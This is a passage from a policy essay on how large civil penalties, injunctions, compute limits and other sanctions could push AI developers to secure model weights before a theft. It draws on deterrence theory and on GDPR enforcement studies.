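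Businesses reasonably complain about this method. ATRA's *Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties* objects that the trial court counted brochures whether or not anyone had received or read them. But judges can limit the total by lowering the penalty per violation. In a case about Ashford University's sales calls, an expert for the state analysed a random sample of 2,234 calls, and the court concluded that 1,243,099 calls had been misleading (Tushnet, *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling*, 2024). The trial court's penalty of about $22 million came to roughly $18 a call.

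These cases suggest that California could win a large penalty from an AI developer for a widely read false statement, but not for running a dangerous laboratory. International Business Times UK reports that the state alleges about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. If each agent counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1.75 million per defendant. If each reader counted as a violation, a false claim about security read by 200,001 Californians could carry a maximum penalty of more than $500 million, even if the underlying weakness was minor. The daily fine in RAISE Act 2.0 would avoid this problem.

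### Why faster research makes haste more valuable

CBS News reports that Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right, a developer that falls short on security not only saves money but also grows and develops models faster.

The $50 million in the illustration covers only the cost of the upgrade. Suppose the upgrade also stops research for two weeks, and each week of progress is worth $100 million to the developer, which is less than a tenth of Anthropic's average weekly revenue in the third quarter. The gain from postponing the upgrade rises to $250 million, and the fine must exceed $2.5 billion. If AI then doubles the pace of research, a two-week stop loses as much progress as a four-week stop did before. The upgrade still costs $50 million, but the gain from postponing it rises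 to $450 million, and the fine must exceed $4.5 billion.

A theft would hurt the developer too, so the formula should subtract the developer's own expected losses from its gain. But most of the harm might fall on other people. France's data protection regulator says economic theory predicts that companies left to regulate themselves will invest too little in security (CNIL, 2025).

A fixed penalty cap of $1 million deters less as research speeds up. A cap set as a percentage of revenue adjusts better, but a developer can gain a great deal from faster research before it sells anything based on the results.

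### Penalising weak security before a theft

A fine can't recover stolen weights. The thief can copy the file as often as it likes, and no American court can make a foreign intelligence service delete it. A penalty therefore has to get developers to improve their security before a theft.

Polinsky and Shavell compare penalising a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with penalising it only if the tank leaks. Either approach can deter in principle, but the penalty for using a substandard tank can be smaller because most such tanks don't leak in any given year. This matters when a leak would cause more damage than the company could pay for.

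Theft of model weights is an extreme case. Suppose postponing the $50 million upgrade adds a 1 per cent chance of a theft that would do $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so the public would want the developer to pay for the upgrade. Polinsky and Shavell's formula divides the harm by the chance of a penalty. If that chance is one in ten, the formula gives a fine of $2 billion for the missing safeguard. A fine of just over $500 million would be enough to deter this developer, but $2 billion would also deter one that stood to save anything up to $200 million. If the state waited for a theft and had a one-in-ten chance of penalising it, the formula would give a fine of $200 billion, which hardly any company could pay.

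The weakness of this approach is that nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of a theft is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. A regulator can usually measure harm more easily after an accident, but waiting wouldn't help much if nobody discovered the theft.

### Evidence from data protection

No state has yet tested whether large fines improve the security of model weights. The closest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Researchers have found that companies took security more seriously under the GDPR, but have had more trouble showing that the fines were the reason.

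In *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (2023), Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum studied two changes in British law. From 2015 the data protection regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before issuing some fines. In 2018 the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever was higher. The researchers used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to identify the industries most exposed to the regulator. They compared job advertisements in more and less exposed industries within the same local labour markets, before and after each change.

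The share of job advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26 per cent in the exposed industries after the first change and by 52 per cent after the second. Companies responded even though the regulator rarely fined anyone. From 2012 to mid-2018, it issued about five fines a year, while more than 300 cases a year ended in advice.

The result for the higher maximum is the more convincing. The 2015 change concerned rules on marketing messages and cookies, and the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so companies may already have been preparing for it. When the researchers left out manufacturing, the first effect became less reliable, while the second fell to 42 per cent but remained reliable. However, the 2018 law also required companies to report breaches within 72 hours, and the study measured hiring rather than break-ins. It also found that, in the exposed industries, the entry rate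 of new firms fell by up to 12 per cent and the closure rate rose by up to 13 per cent.

*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) examined thefts directly, using records of stolen data that criminals traded online between January 2017 and November 2023. Frailey compared countries covered by the GDPR with others, before and after it took effect, and found that the law reduced the number of traded breaches by about 60 per cent. But the total number of stolen records didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, because the average package of stolen data from the regulated countries grew by nearly 70 per cent in the long run.

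Frailey's explanation is that hackers concentrated on larger targets because small ones were no longer worth the effort. That is discouraging for AI security, because frontier developers are among the most valuable targets. Under the GDPR, companies also reduced their exposure by storing less personal data, but an AI developer needs all of a model's weights to run it.

Share prices may add to the pressure from fines. Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto studied American companies and linked the GDPR to about ten fewer breaches a year, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity*. Across 62 breaches, they found that companies subject to the GDPR lost up to 5.3 per cent more of their market value than others in the five days around the announcement, the University of East Anglia reports. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought for its listing,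 a fall of that size would be about $74 billion. But investors can react only to a breach they hear about, and a theft of weights might stay secret.

None of these studies isolates the effect of fines. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) argues that the regulation encourages better security, but that the effect of the notification rules would be hard to separate from that of the rest of the regulation. CNIL estimates that notifying people of breaches has produced between €585 million and €1.4 billion in benefits across the EU by reducing identity theft, with 82 per cent going to companies. The evidence supports raising the maximum fine, and it also suggests requiring companies to report thefts.

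### What other sanctions would achieve, and what they would cost the public

A fine mostly moves money from a company to the state, so Polinsky and Shavell treat it as cheaper for society than prison. Other sanctions can do more to change a developer's conduct, but other people bear more of the cost:

| Sanction | Main cost to the public |
|---|---|
| Fine | The cost of the case, and possibly less money for the developer's repairs |
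| Injunction | Years of supervision by a court, and the risk of fixing an outdated safeguard in place |
| Surrender of profits | Long disputes over what the developer gained |
| Limits on computing power | Slower research, including work on medicine and cyber defence |
| Personal liability for officers | Fewer good candidates for security jobs, and excessive caution where the rules are vague |
| Ban on sale | Lost services for customers who did nothing wrong |

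**Surrendering profits** wouldn't deter the developer in the illustration. With a one-in-ten chance of having to give back the $50 million, it would expect to lose only $5 million.

**An injunction** also does little to deter a developer before it is caught, since the worst outcome is having to do the work it should have done already. But it is the only one of these sanctions that orders the repair. It also makes later violations riskier, because a court is now watching and can punish disobedience as contempt.

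**Limits on computing power** would reduce what a developer gains by rushing. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. Losing a tenth of its computing power for a month would therefore cost it about $560 million in revenue, if the loss fell evenly across its business. A limit on research computing alone would spare current customers but delay any discoveries and products the research might produce.

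A ban on sale would cost even more. Anthropic would lose about $550 million in revenue if all its products were off the market for three days, and the withdrawal of two of its models in June lasted 19 days. A ban would also take away tools that customers rely on, including some that protect their own systems, without making the model weights any safer.

**Personal liability** could influence managers even if the penalty were modest, unless the company or its insurer could pay it. Shareholders would pay a $500 million fine on the company, while the manager who postponed the upgrade might keep a bonus for meeting the schedule. Florida's suit over ChatGPT names Altman personally as well as five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land. The rule would need to be precise, because people who can't tell whether they are complying have a reason to take excessive precautions. Liability for knowingly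 signing a false statement about who can access the weights would be more precise than liability for "inadequate security".

Regulators could also make fines more effective by increasing the chance of a penalty. If routine inspections of access lists caught the developer nine times out of ten, a fine of just over $56 million would be enough to make the $50 million upgrade worthwhile. SB 53's $1 million for a single violation would still be far too small, but 30 days of fines for a repeat violation under RAISE Act 2.0 would be enough. Nobody would have to switch off a model, but either the public or developers would have to pay for the inspectors.
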